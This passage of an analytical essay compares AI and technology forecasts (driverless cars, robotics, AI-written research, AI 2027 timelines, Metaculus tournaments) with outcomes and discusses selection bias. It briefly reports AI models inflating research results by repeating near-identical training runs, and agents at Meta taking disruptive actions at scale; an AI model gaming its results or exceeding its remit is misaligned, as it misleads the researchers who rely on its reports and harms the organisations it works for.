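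Longer-range forecasts are probably less accurate mainly because they leave time for more announcements like that one. LEAP's experts do not seem to have allowed for this. They expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 but gave only a 50% chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about three years. If the horizon was about five hours in November and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

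## Milestones that came late or have not come

Forecasters have also expected some milestones too soon. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have large numbers of driverless cars in ride services by 2021, and it never did. A milestone is *late* if it was reached after the forecast date. A milestone not yet reached is *overdue* if that date has passed and *unmet* if the date is still in the future.

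| Milestone | Forecast by | Forecast date | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides in large cities | General Motors, 2017 | 2019 | late (2022) |
| Ford's own driverless cars, in volume | Ford, 2016 | 2021 | overdue |
| 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips driverless | LEAP experts, 2025 | 2027 | unmet |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | ESPAI, 2016 | by early 2022 | overdue |
| Wire a new house | ESPAI, 2023 | about 2040 | unmet |
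| Replicate a machine-learning paper | ESPAI, 2023 | about 2035 | unmet |
| Write a high-quality machine-learning paper | ESPAI, 2023 | about 2042 | unmet |
| Make radiologists obsolete | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | 2021 | overdue |
| AI smarter than any human | Elon Musk, founder of xAI, 2024 | end of 2025 | overdue |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2025 | 2025 | late |
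| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | September 2025 | late (by September 2026, at Anthropic) |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | AI Futures Project, 2025 | June 2025 | late (October 2025) |
| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project, 2025 | end of 2027 | unmet |

An unmet milestone is not evidence of a mistake if its forecast date is still ahead. No robot can wire a house in 2026, but researchers who expect one to do so in about 2040 may still be right. Arrival after a median forecast date is only weak evidence of a mistake. Overdue milestones are harder to judge because the size of the error is unknown until they are met.

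### Driverless cars

Engineers grade driverless cars by level. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human ready to take over, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at AI conferences in 2018 how likely Level 4 cars were to be available by the end of 2019, and Level 5 cars by the end of 2021. Of the 157 experts, 41 answered 0% or 100% to at least one of the survey's four short-term questions, which included these two, and that much certainty was hard to justify. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, only ten months after the Level 4 date, but Level 5 cars are still not available.

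Car makers were more optimistic. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch driverless rides in large cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise opened such a service in San Francisco in 2022, three years late, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024.

Waymo's service has kept growing, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but so large a difference over that distance is unlikely to be due to luck.

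Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. At Waymo's scale, even very rare failures happen often. If 99.99% of rides went perfectly, there would still be

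*500,000 × 0.01% = 50*

rides a week that did not.

The LEAP panel's forecast for these services has a year left to run. FRI asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in cars with Level 4 automation or above in 2027, and gave a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024. The experts' median forecast was 7.3%. The superforecaster Dan Mayland predicted 2.2%. He assumed that the share would double every year, which would make it about 1.1% at the end of 2026.

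Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024. If the total number of ride-hailing trips has not changed since, its share is now about

*0.27% × 500,000 ÷ 150,000 = 0.9%*

Other companies' driverless cars would add a little to this. The share is close to Mayland's path, but it would have to grow about eightfold in a year to match the experts' forecast.

Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation, manufacturing and city-by-city expansion. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, meaning that its abilities improve faster than companies can put them to use. If his own forecast proved too high, he thought the most likely cause would be an accident followed by a regulatory backlash, because a single year without growth would halve the forecast. The freeway ban is a mild example of such a backlash.

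### Laundry and house wiring

The laundry task requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Researchers in 2016 expected this to be feasible within about five and a half years. In early 2023, Levermore judged that it had not yet been done and found that robotics in general had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected.

In October 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that emptied a dryer and folded the clothes. Folding clothes in a demonstration is easier than matching shop staff. Showing that a robot can match them would require a timed comparison on an ordinary pile of laundry, and nobody seems to have published one, so the task is best counted as overdue. It could still have been feasible in the survey's sense if no leading laboratory seriously tried it.

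The researchers surveyed in 2023 again expected robots to fold laundry within ten years. They also expected robots to build any LEGO set from its instructions, and a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets, within the same period. House wiring was the only physical task they placed further away. Grace and colleagues report a median of 17 years for a robot that can wire a new home from a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would get. Wiring is much harder than folding shirts on a table because every house is different and mistakes are dangerous.

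Mayland mentions a well-known explanation for the slow progress of robots, Moravec's paradox. It holds that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while tasks people do without thinking, such as picking things up, are often hard for them. That would explain why forecasts could be too early for laundry and decades too late for famous theorems.

### Writing and replicating research papers

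The median forecast in the 2023 survey was that AI would be able to write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years. The task was to take a one-sentence research question, do the study, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human input.

A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. A paper by Intology's Zochi got into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

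Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give reasons to discount such successes. The NeurIPS conference has twice had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each of ten weak papers has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one gets in is

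*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used stricter judges. They gave the research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

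The two agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed ideas close to those in the original papers but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats, although they needed a new approach.

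The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers is also a very small sample. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool gave much the same result, so the choice of model or software probably wasn't the main problem.

Epoch AI tested a narrower skill, inventing a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed down training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

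Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Their reasoning referred to this effect. A researcher would have to check all such work by hand, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and judged them at or near the standard for a workshop, but below the standard for a main conference.

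Replicating a published paper, which the researchers put 12 years away, looks closer. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from the original code and data, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, according to *AI R&D Automation*. But running existing code is easier than rebuilding a study from its description. When Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the target paper's text, the model still fell short of the published result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also fell short, though they had probably seen the paper in training.

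Agents do much better when a computer can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce a model's faults, such as deceiving or flattering people. The best of the agents' methods scored higher on benchmarks than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected, so the difference in results came mostly from the type of task. Forecasts of "AI doing research" can therefore look early or late depending on which type of task they cover.

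### Forecasts by AI leaders

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the forecast's latest date. Anthropic may have crossed 90% earlier, so for its own code the forecast was off by at most a year.

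The predicted milestone is probably still overdue for code in general. Anthropic's engineers, who use its newest models all day, are not typical programmers. But nobody counts the world's code, so a forecast about it is almost impossible to confirm or refute.

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 prominent predictions. Only the olympiad gold medal had come true on time, and the forecasts by Amodei, Hinton, Musk and Altman were misses. The sample is small, and the website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme.

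Its verdicts are also yes or no, so a forecast that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, considered how late developments arrived and reached a more favorable conclusion. He found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast falls at the slow end of that range.

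Whether some forecasts count as misses depends on what the forecaster meant. Hinton said that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training new radiologists. His forecast about reading scans was about accuracy, but people have mostly judged it by whether radiologists still have jobs. They do, and an article summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had changed their work without replacing them.

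Altman's forecast that agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 is even vaguer. The AI Forecast Ledger counts it as missed. Two forecasters from the AI Futures Project had made a very similar prediction, that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, and they judged it fairly accurate because programmers had begun to hand whole tasks to coding agents. By late 2026, Anthropic's figures left little doubt that agents had joined the workforce in programming, so "late" seems the fairest classification. Agents have had more trouble in other work. *The Wire* summarises a report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on agents, some of which had taken disruptive actions on a large scale.

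### How *AI 2027* has held up

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming by early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so if superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, that will be only weak evidence against their views.

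Two of the scenario's writers have graded its early part. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with how fast it moves in the scenario. A ratio of 1 means that reality kept pace. Overall they found a ratio of about 0.65. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027, and at this pace those months of progress would take

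*21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months*

so the events of January 2027 would come at the end of that year, and those of December 2027 in mid-2029.

The ratio depends a lot on how one calculates it. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but the average over individual predictions is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. For time horizons alone, the ratio is 0.66 when measured against the published graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 when measured against the curve that their model should have produced. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade because forecasters should answer for what they published.

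The gap has since narrowed. Using data up to the summer, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. One reason is that coding agents had improved faster than the three forecasters expected. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

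In November, AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress went from behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, forecasters who had been too early on most of their 2025 numbers had become too cautious about this speed-up.

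All these grades come from people with an interest in the result. But they published their errors and the full list of predictions, so others can check their work.

### Use and profit

Forecasts of how much work AI can do are hard to score because they usually concern what is feasible, while surveys measure what people do. In 2018 the median expert in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that the figure would be 40% in 2023 and 60% in 2028. Nobody has measured the share in a way that would settle whether the 2023 forecast came true.

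AI use has grown quickly from a low level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled. Todd reports that most LEAP panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so adoption came a little early on this measure. Panelists mostly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

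AI has been slower to affect company profits. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Without an earlier forecast of that share, the effect on profits can't be called late.

One reason for the gap is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. By mid-November the best score had risen to 82%, but Epoch AI found that no model did any complete task to the standard it expects of an employee.

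### What the late forecasts have in common

The most obvious explanation for the delays, the need for physical action, fits the laundry task and perhaps driverless cars, but not writing code, reading scans or writing research papers, which all happen on a computer. It doesn't fit Waymo's history perfectly either, since the company's driverless service began within a year of the Level 4 date that the 2018 survey asked about. Expanding the service from one city to many has taken much longer.

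Slow adoption explains some of the rest. A hospital can't dismiss its radiologists just because a program reads scans well, and Waymo needs more cars and faces more regulators with each new city. But adoption isn't always slower than forecasters expect, as AI companies' revenue exceeded forecasts. The AI Digest respondents expected about half of the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025. Even Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted too little, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. LEAP's superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July.

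The main difference is probably whether a system must do all of a job or only part of it. Companies will pay for a model that writes most of a program if a person can correct the rest, so revenue can grow long before the model is reliable enough to work alone. A driverless car has nobody to correct it at a construction site. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did nearly everything a paper requires, but they did not detect that their approach had failed, which was enough for rejection. Amodei's forecast covered a share of the work, with engineers still reviewing it, and for Anthropic's code the forecast was off by at most a year.

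The Navier–Stokes solution is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents did nearly all of the work without help. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and so can software if the proof is in Lean. An agent that can test its own work can discard failed attempts before anyone sees them, which a car in traffic cannot do. Easy checking still doesn't guarantee that a milestone will come early. Models scored lower on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than the AI Digest respondents expected, even though the benchmark is graded automatically.

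A forecast's accuracy may depend as much on who made it as on its subject. General Motors, Ford, Altman, Amodei and Musk were all forecasting products their own companies were building, and optimism helps attract investors and staff. Academic researchers' forecasts were too early for laundry, but when they were wrong about mathematics and language, they were usually too late. But commercial interest does not always make a forecast too early, since Hassabis was nearly right about the Millennium problems.

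## Whether forecasters underestimate AI systematically

Many of the forecasts discussed so far are well known because their outcomes were striking. Several studies have instead scored whole collections of questions, including unremarkable ones. In these studies, whether forecasters underestimated or overestimated AI depended on what they were forecasting, and there was no general tendency to underestimate it.

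### The first Metaculus studies

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, scored community forecasts on 64 questions. Dillon used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life to avoid counting forecasts made when the answer was already obvious.

Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline, typically a few months away. The community's probabilities added up to about 17.5 developments, but 11 happened. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. Dillon still considered this weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, because progress on one AI question often comes with progress on others.

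The community's Brier score on these 41 questions was 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 expected if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so the score does not show this bias.

Another 16 questions asked for a number. Progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, but only two results fell within the middle 50% of the forecast distribution. With calibrated forecasts, eight would fall there on average, and two or fewer would do so about 0.2% of the time if the questions were independent. The forecasters' main fault on these questions was overconfidence. The last seven questions asked for dates. Six of the events came early, but early events can also be scored sooner.

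In 2023, Metaculus reviewed 152 of its own AI questions in response to a claim that its forecasts were barely better than chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. The review shows that the forecasts contained real information, but it measured only their accuracy, so it does not show whether they were too cautious.

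### The AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned 111 forecasting questions from Metaculus and offered prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, all of them numerical.

Prieto measured bias by finding the percentile at which each result fell in the final forecast. On COCO, a test of finding objects in images, the middle half of the forecast for June 2021 ran from 57.3 to 57.6. The best score was 58.7, at the 97th percentile. For measures on which a lower number meant faster progress, Prieto reversed the scale, so an average above the 50th percentile means forecasters expected too little progress.

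A statistical test across all 69 questions found no departure from the even spread that calibrated forecasts produce. Combining the questions masked errors in opposite directions.

| Kind of question | Number | Average percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63rd |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37th |
| Computing power | 10 | 24th |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 23rd |

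Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. Chance could explain the smaller error on economic indicators.

Most of the benchmark errors were small. The COCO result was only 1.3 points above the forecast median, but forecasters had expected almost no change from the existing record and had given a very narrow range. Of the 32 benchmark results, 15 were above the 75th percentile, compared with the eight a calibrated forecaster would expect.

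Some of the overestimates were much larger. The median forecast for how much graphics performance a dollar would buy in January 2022 was about three times too high, because supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners had raised chip prices. Prieto also doubted that some of these questions measured AI progress. Several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers in a six-month period, which depends on conference deadlines.

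Prieto also looked at 34 questions from an earlier series, 23 yes-or-no and 11 numeric, and found no bias in either type. Dillon found that forecasters tended to predict too much progress, Prieto found no overall lean, and the benchmark forecasts were too low. These results are compatible because each collection had a different mix of question types. The collections also overlap, so they do not independently confirm each other.

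About 70% of the tournament forecasts gave the result a higher probability than a flat distribution would have, which Prieto described as narrowly beating chance. A Metaculus researcher objected in the discussion under *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats a flat distribution on only two-thirds of rolls. The researcher also asked whether the benchmark error was due to chance. Prieto was 80% confident the error was real, but thought forecasters had already begun to correct it.

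### The XPT beyond AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, covering weapons, energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The participants who had underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated climate technology, so general caution about technology cannot explain their AI forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

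The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which both rules predict well. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although the experts did better on AI.

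The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

Pooling forecasts helps because individual forecasters' errors partly cancel out. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts shrinks the error to about a tenth. Averaging does not shrink an error that everyone shares, so it could not correct the AI forecasts, where both groups erred in the same direction.

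The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust.

### The combined record

The table compares the main forecasts from all these cases with what happened. "Faster" means progress exceeded the forecast. The table leaves out collections that record only hits and misses, because a miss in such a list can be an event that people never thought likely. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), for example, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among its own predictions from 2018 to 2024.

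| Question | Forecasters and date | Time ahead | Direction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 benchmark scores | Metaculus tournament, 2020–21 | 4 months to 2 years | faster | 63rd percentile on average |
| MATH and MMLU | Hypermind, 2021 | 10 months | faster | 38 and 10 points |
| Two image and video tests | Hypermind, 2021 | 10 months | close | under 4 points |
| MATH | Hypermind, 2021 | almost 4 years | faster | about 43 points |
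| MATH and MMLU | Steinhardt, 2022 | 1 year | close | 41st and 66th percentiles |
| MATH and MMLU | Metaculus, 2022 | 3 years | faster; close | at least 7 points; about 0 |
| Three exams | XPT, 2022 | 2 years | faster | gave the results 30% (experts) and 12% (superforecasters) |
| Five benchmarks | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 1 year | mixed | 7 points too high to 20 too low |
| Hardest programming problems | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 1 year | faster | at least 19 points |
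| 80% time horizon | LEAP experts, April 2026 | 8 months | faster | 3.4 hours forecast, about 5 by November |
| 50% time horizon | Cotra, January 2026 | 1 year | close so far | 24 hours forecast, 27 by November |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | 4 years | faster | gave it 8% and 16% |
| Olympiad gold | XPT, 2022 | 3 years | faster | gave it 8.6% (experts) and 2.3% (superforecasters) |
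| Virology test | Biosecurity experts and superforecasters | over 5 years | faster | about 5 years |
| Millennium problem | ESPAI, 2023 | 27 years | faster | 24 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, July 2026 | over 13 years | faster | over 13 years |
| 32 tasks | ESPAI, 2016 | 5½ years | close | 9 expected, 10 done |
| Ten tasks | Cotra, January 2026 | 1 year | close so far | 5 expected by December, 3 or 4 done by August |
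| 41 developments | Metaculus, to 2021 | under 1 year | slower | 17.5 expected, 11 happened |
| AI company revenue | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 1 year | faster | almost double the forecast |
| Ten economic indicators | Metaculus tournament, 2020–21 | 4 months to 2 years | slightly slower | 37th percentile on average |
| Computing power | Metaculus tournament, 2020–21 | 4 months to 2 years | slower | 24th percentile on average |
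| Number of papers | Metaculus tournament, 2020–21 | 4 months to 2 years | slower | 23rd percentile on average |
| 15 quantities in *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, 2025 | up to 9 months | slower | about 65% of the forecast pace |
| Driverless rides in large cities | General Motors, 2017 | 2 years | slower | 3 years |
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, 2025 | 6 months | slower | up to a year, at Anthropic |
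| Hydrogen and carbon capture | XPT, 2022 | 2 years | slower | cost about double; capture 32 to 60 times less |

The kind of question best predicts whether a forecast underestimated or overestimated progress. Every forecast about olympiad medals, expert science tests and famous theorems predicted too late a date, regardless of who made it. Benchmark forecasts were too low or about right, with few exceptions. Forecasts about physical technology predicted dates that were too early.

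How far ahead a forecast was made matters less to its accuracy than the table suggests. The errors of a decade or more all come from long-range forecasts because only those can be a decade late. Hypermind's ten-month forecast for MATH was off by 38 points, while the 2016 researchers were about right over more than five years. Within the tournament, Prieto found that forecasts closing about two years before the result were no less accurate than those closing a few months before.

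Differences between forecasters are also fairly small. Todd compared LEAP's forecasts with results up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders or people describing very rapid progress, as in *AI 2027*.

### Few independent surprises

The tournament's 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 tests and indexes, because forecasters predicted scores on the same ones for several dates. On One Billion Word, a test of predicting text, the record was the same in January 2022 and February 2023. Forecasters had underestimated it both times, so one result counts as two errors.

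If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions carry about as much information as

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent ones. With 32 questions and a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, that is about three. The tournament's average percentile of 63 would be 2.5 standard errors above 50 if all 32 questions were independent. It would be 1.6 above with 13 independent questions and only 0.8 with three, which is easily chance.

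The other sets share causes too. Chain-of-thought prompting helped produce Minerva's 2022 jump on MATH, which beat three of Hypermind's four yearly forecasts at once. Reasoning models then produced the olympiad and informatics medals, o3's result on the virology test, and the leap on FrontierMath while the AI Digest survey was open. In 2026, larger budgets let OpenAI run thousands of agents on the Millennium problems, and one of the company's October results became the starting point for the Riemann proof.

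Most of the "faster" rows therefore reflect perhaps three to five separate surprises. If three independent developments were each equally likely to exceed or fall short of expectations, all three would exceed them one time in eight.

The overestimates also share causes. High chip prices explain the two largest misses on computing power, and the 2022 fall in share prices left the forecasts for Alphabet and a fund of technology companies too high.

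### Errors that forecasters could have corrected

Calling an error systematic is useful only if forecasters could have corrected it in advance. They would have needed to know which questions to adjust and in which direction, and the adjustment would have to improve later forecasts as well as the ones it was based on.

Raising one-year benchmark forecasts made them more accurate in 2022, but it probably no longer would. Steinhardt raised his forecasts partly because earlier ones had been too low, and the results were close to his medians. By the winter of 2024–25, there was little underestimation left to correct. On the five AI Digest benchmarks, the actual gain averaged about 1.2 times the expected gain, but raising every expected gain by 20% would have improved the forecasts only on Cybench and OSWorld and made the other three worse.

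Some of the benchmark error came from misjudging exponential growth. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and the best score reached 40% a year before then. He had not fully appreciated that when scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Starting from 2%, a forecaster who adds two points at each step will predict 10% after four steps, while doubling at each step gives 32%. Todd writes that he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

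Long-range forecasts for difficult written problems in mathematics, science and programming meet the test best. By late 2022, results on the MATH benchmark had clearly warned that such forecasts could be too late, but for four more years forecasters kept predicting dates that were too late. Todd reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054. The estimate in the 2023 survey was 2050, so the date moved later during a year in which AI reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and o1 beat experts on GPQA Diamond.

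The direction of this correction is much clearer than its proper size. Halving the 27-year wait in the 2023 survey gives 2037, which is still more than a decade late. But Levermore found that a smaller correction, dividing the waits for all AI tasks in the 2016 survey by 1.5, made the forecasts considerably worse.

The record does not justify a correction to forecasts of computing power or the number of papers. The errors come from one tournament and a few unusual events, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later found growth in computing power mostly on pace with *AI 2027*. The case for correcting forecasts of physical technology is stronger, since driverless cars, hydrogen and carbon capture all fell short for largely separate reasons, but three technologies are a small sample.

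Forecasts of AI revenue were too low in both 2025 and 2026, which seems like a reason to raise them. However, Todd thinks his own forecast, that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may be the only one of his forecasts that was too optimistic.

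## How selection can make progress look early

In the combined record, forecasts about medals, expert science tests and famous theorems all predicted dates that were too late. Part of this pattern may come from how people choose which forecasts to check. A forecaster can be calibrated over 100 questions and still look much too cautious on the few that people remember.

### Censoring

Suppose forecasters predict 100 milestones. Each has a median of 10 years and the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. If the forecasts are calibrated, the share of milestones that has arrived after *t* years is

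*1 − 0.5^(t/10)*

After three years this is 19%, so about 19 of the 100 milestones have arrived. All of them count as "early", although no forecast was wrong. The other 81 have no arrival dates yet, so any that will arrive late cannot offset the early ones.

| Actual pace of progress | Milestones reached after three years | Average time before the median date |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as forecast | 10 | 8.5 years |
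| As forecast | 19 | 8.6 years |
| Twice as fast as forecast | 34 | 8.6 years |

If a forecast's median is ten years away, any milestone that arrives within three years is at least seven years early. Milestones selected this way would look equally early whatever the pace of progress, so their earliness is almost no evidence of whether the forecasters were right. The number of milestones that arrived is better evidence. If the forecasts were right and the milestones were independent, that number would usually fall within about four of 19, and 34 would be almost impossible. But milestones share causes. With an average correlation of just 0.05, the number would typically vary by nine or ten, and 34 would be only moderately surprising.

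Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. When Lehmann scored the forecasts while some deadlines were still in the future, they seemed too low. The same thing happened with real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events. Thirty-five of those events had deadlines still in the future, so they were in the data only because they had already happened. Including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points.

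Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline is still ahead, even if the event has already happened. For the olympiad gold medal, this keeps the forecasts of Christiano and Yudkowsky, who gave probabilities for a medal by the end of 2025, because that deadline would have passed whether or not an AI had won. It leaves out the forecasts of the XPT participants, who predicted a date, because those would still be open if no AI had won.

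Another XPT question of this kind asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom did so in 2028, the superforecasters' forecast would immediately look terrible, but they get no credit until 2030 if he never does.

Looking only at questions that have been answered can make forecasters seem to have seriously underestimated AI progress, even when they expected slightly too much. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions that asked for the date of some AI development. Seven had been answered by 2021, six of them early, and five of those six before the forecasters' 25th percentile. But forecasters had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of being answered by then. Using the middle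 of each probability band, about seven of those 11 should have been answered. Only four were, or five if a disputed case counts, so the forecasters had expected slightly too much progress.

### Quoting the misses

In November 2025, Metaculus' *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* displayed two related forecasts. The median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, and the median for the next solution of *any* Millennium problem was September 2031. These dates are compatible. If all six open problems had a median of 34 years, with independent and constant chances, the median wait for the first solution would be

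*34 ÷ 6 ≈ 5.7 years*

which gives mid-2031. Whichever problem fell first would then be about 28 years early by its own forecast. Anyone who waits for a famous problem to fall and then looks up its date will find a huge error, even if every forecast was sound.

Forecasts for the whole group give a fairer comparison. In December 2025 a small Manifold market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, gave a 13% chance of at least one solution before 2027. AI solved one in 2026, earlier than the traders thought likely, but not decades earlier. A 13% probability corresponds to 2.9 bits of surprise, close to Yudkowsky's 2.6 bits for the olympiad gold.

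Forecasts that correctly give an event a low probability rarely get news coverage. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, the community gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and no AI produced one. On Metaculus, 293 people also forecast on *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved as "no".

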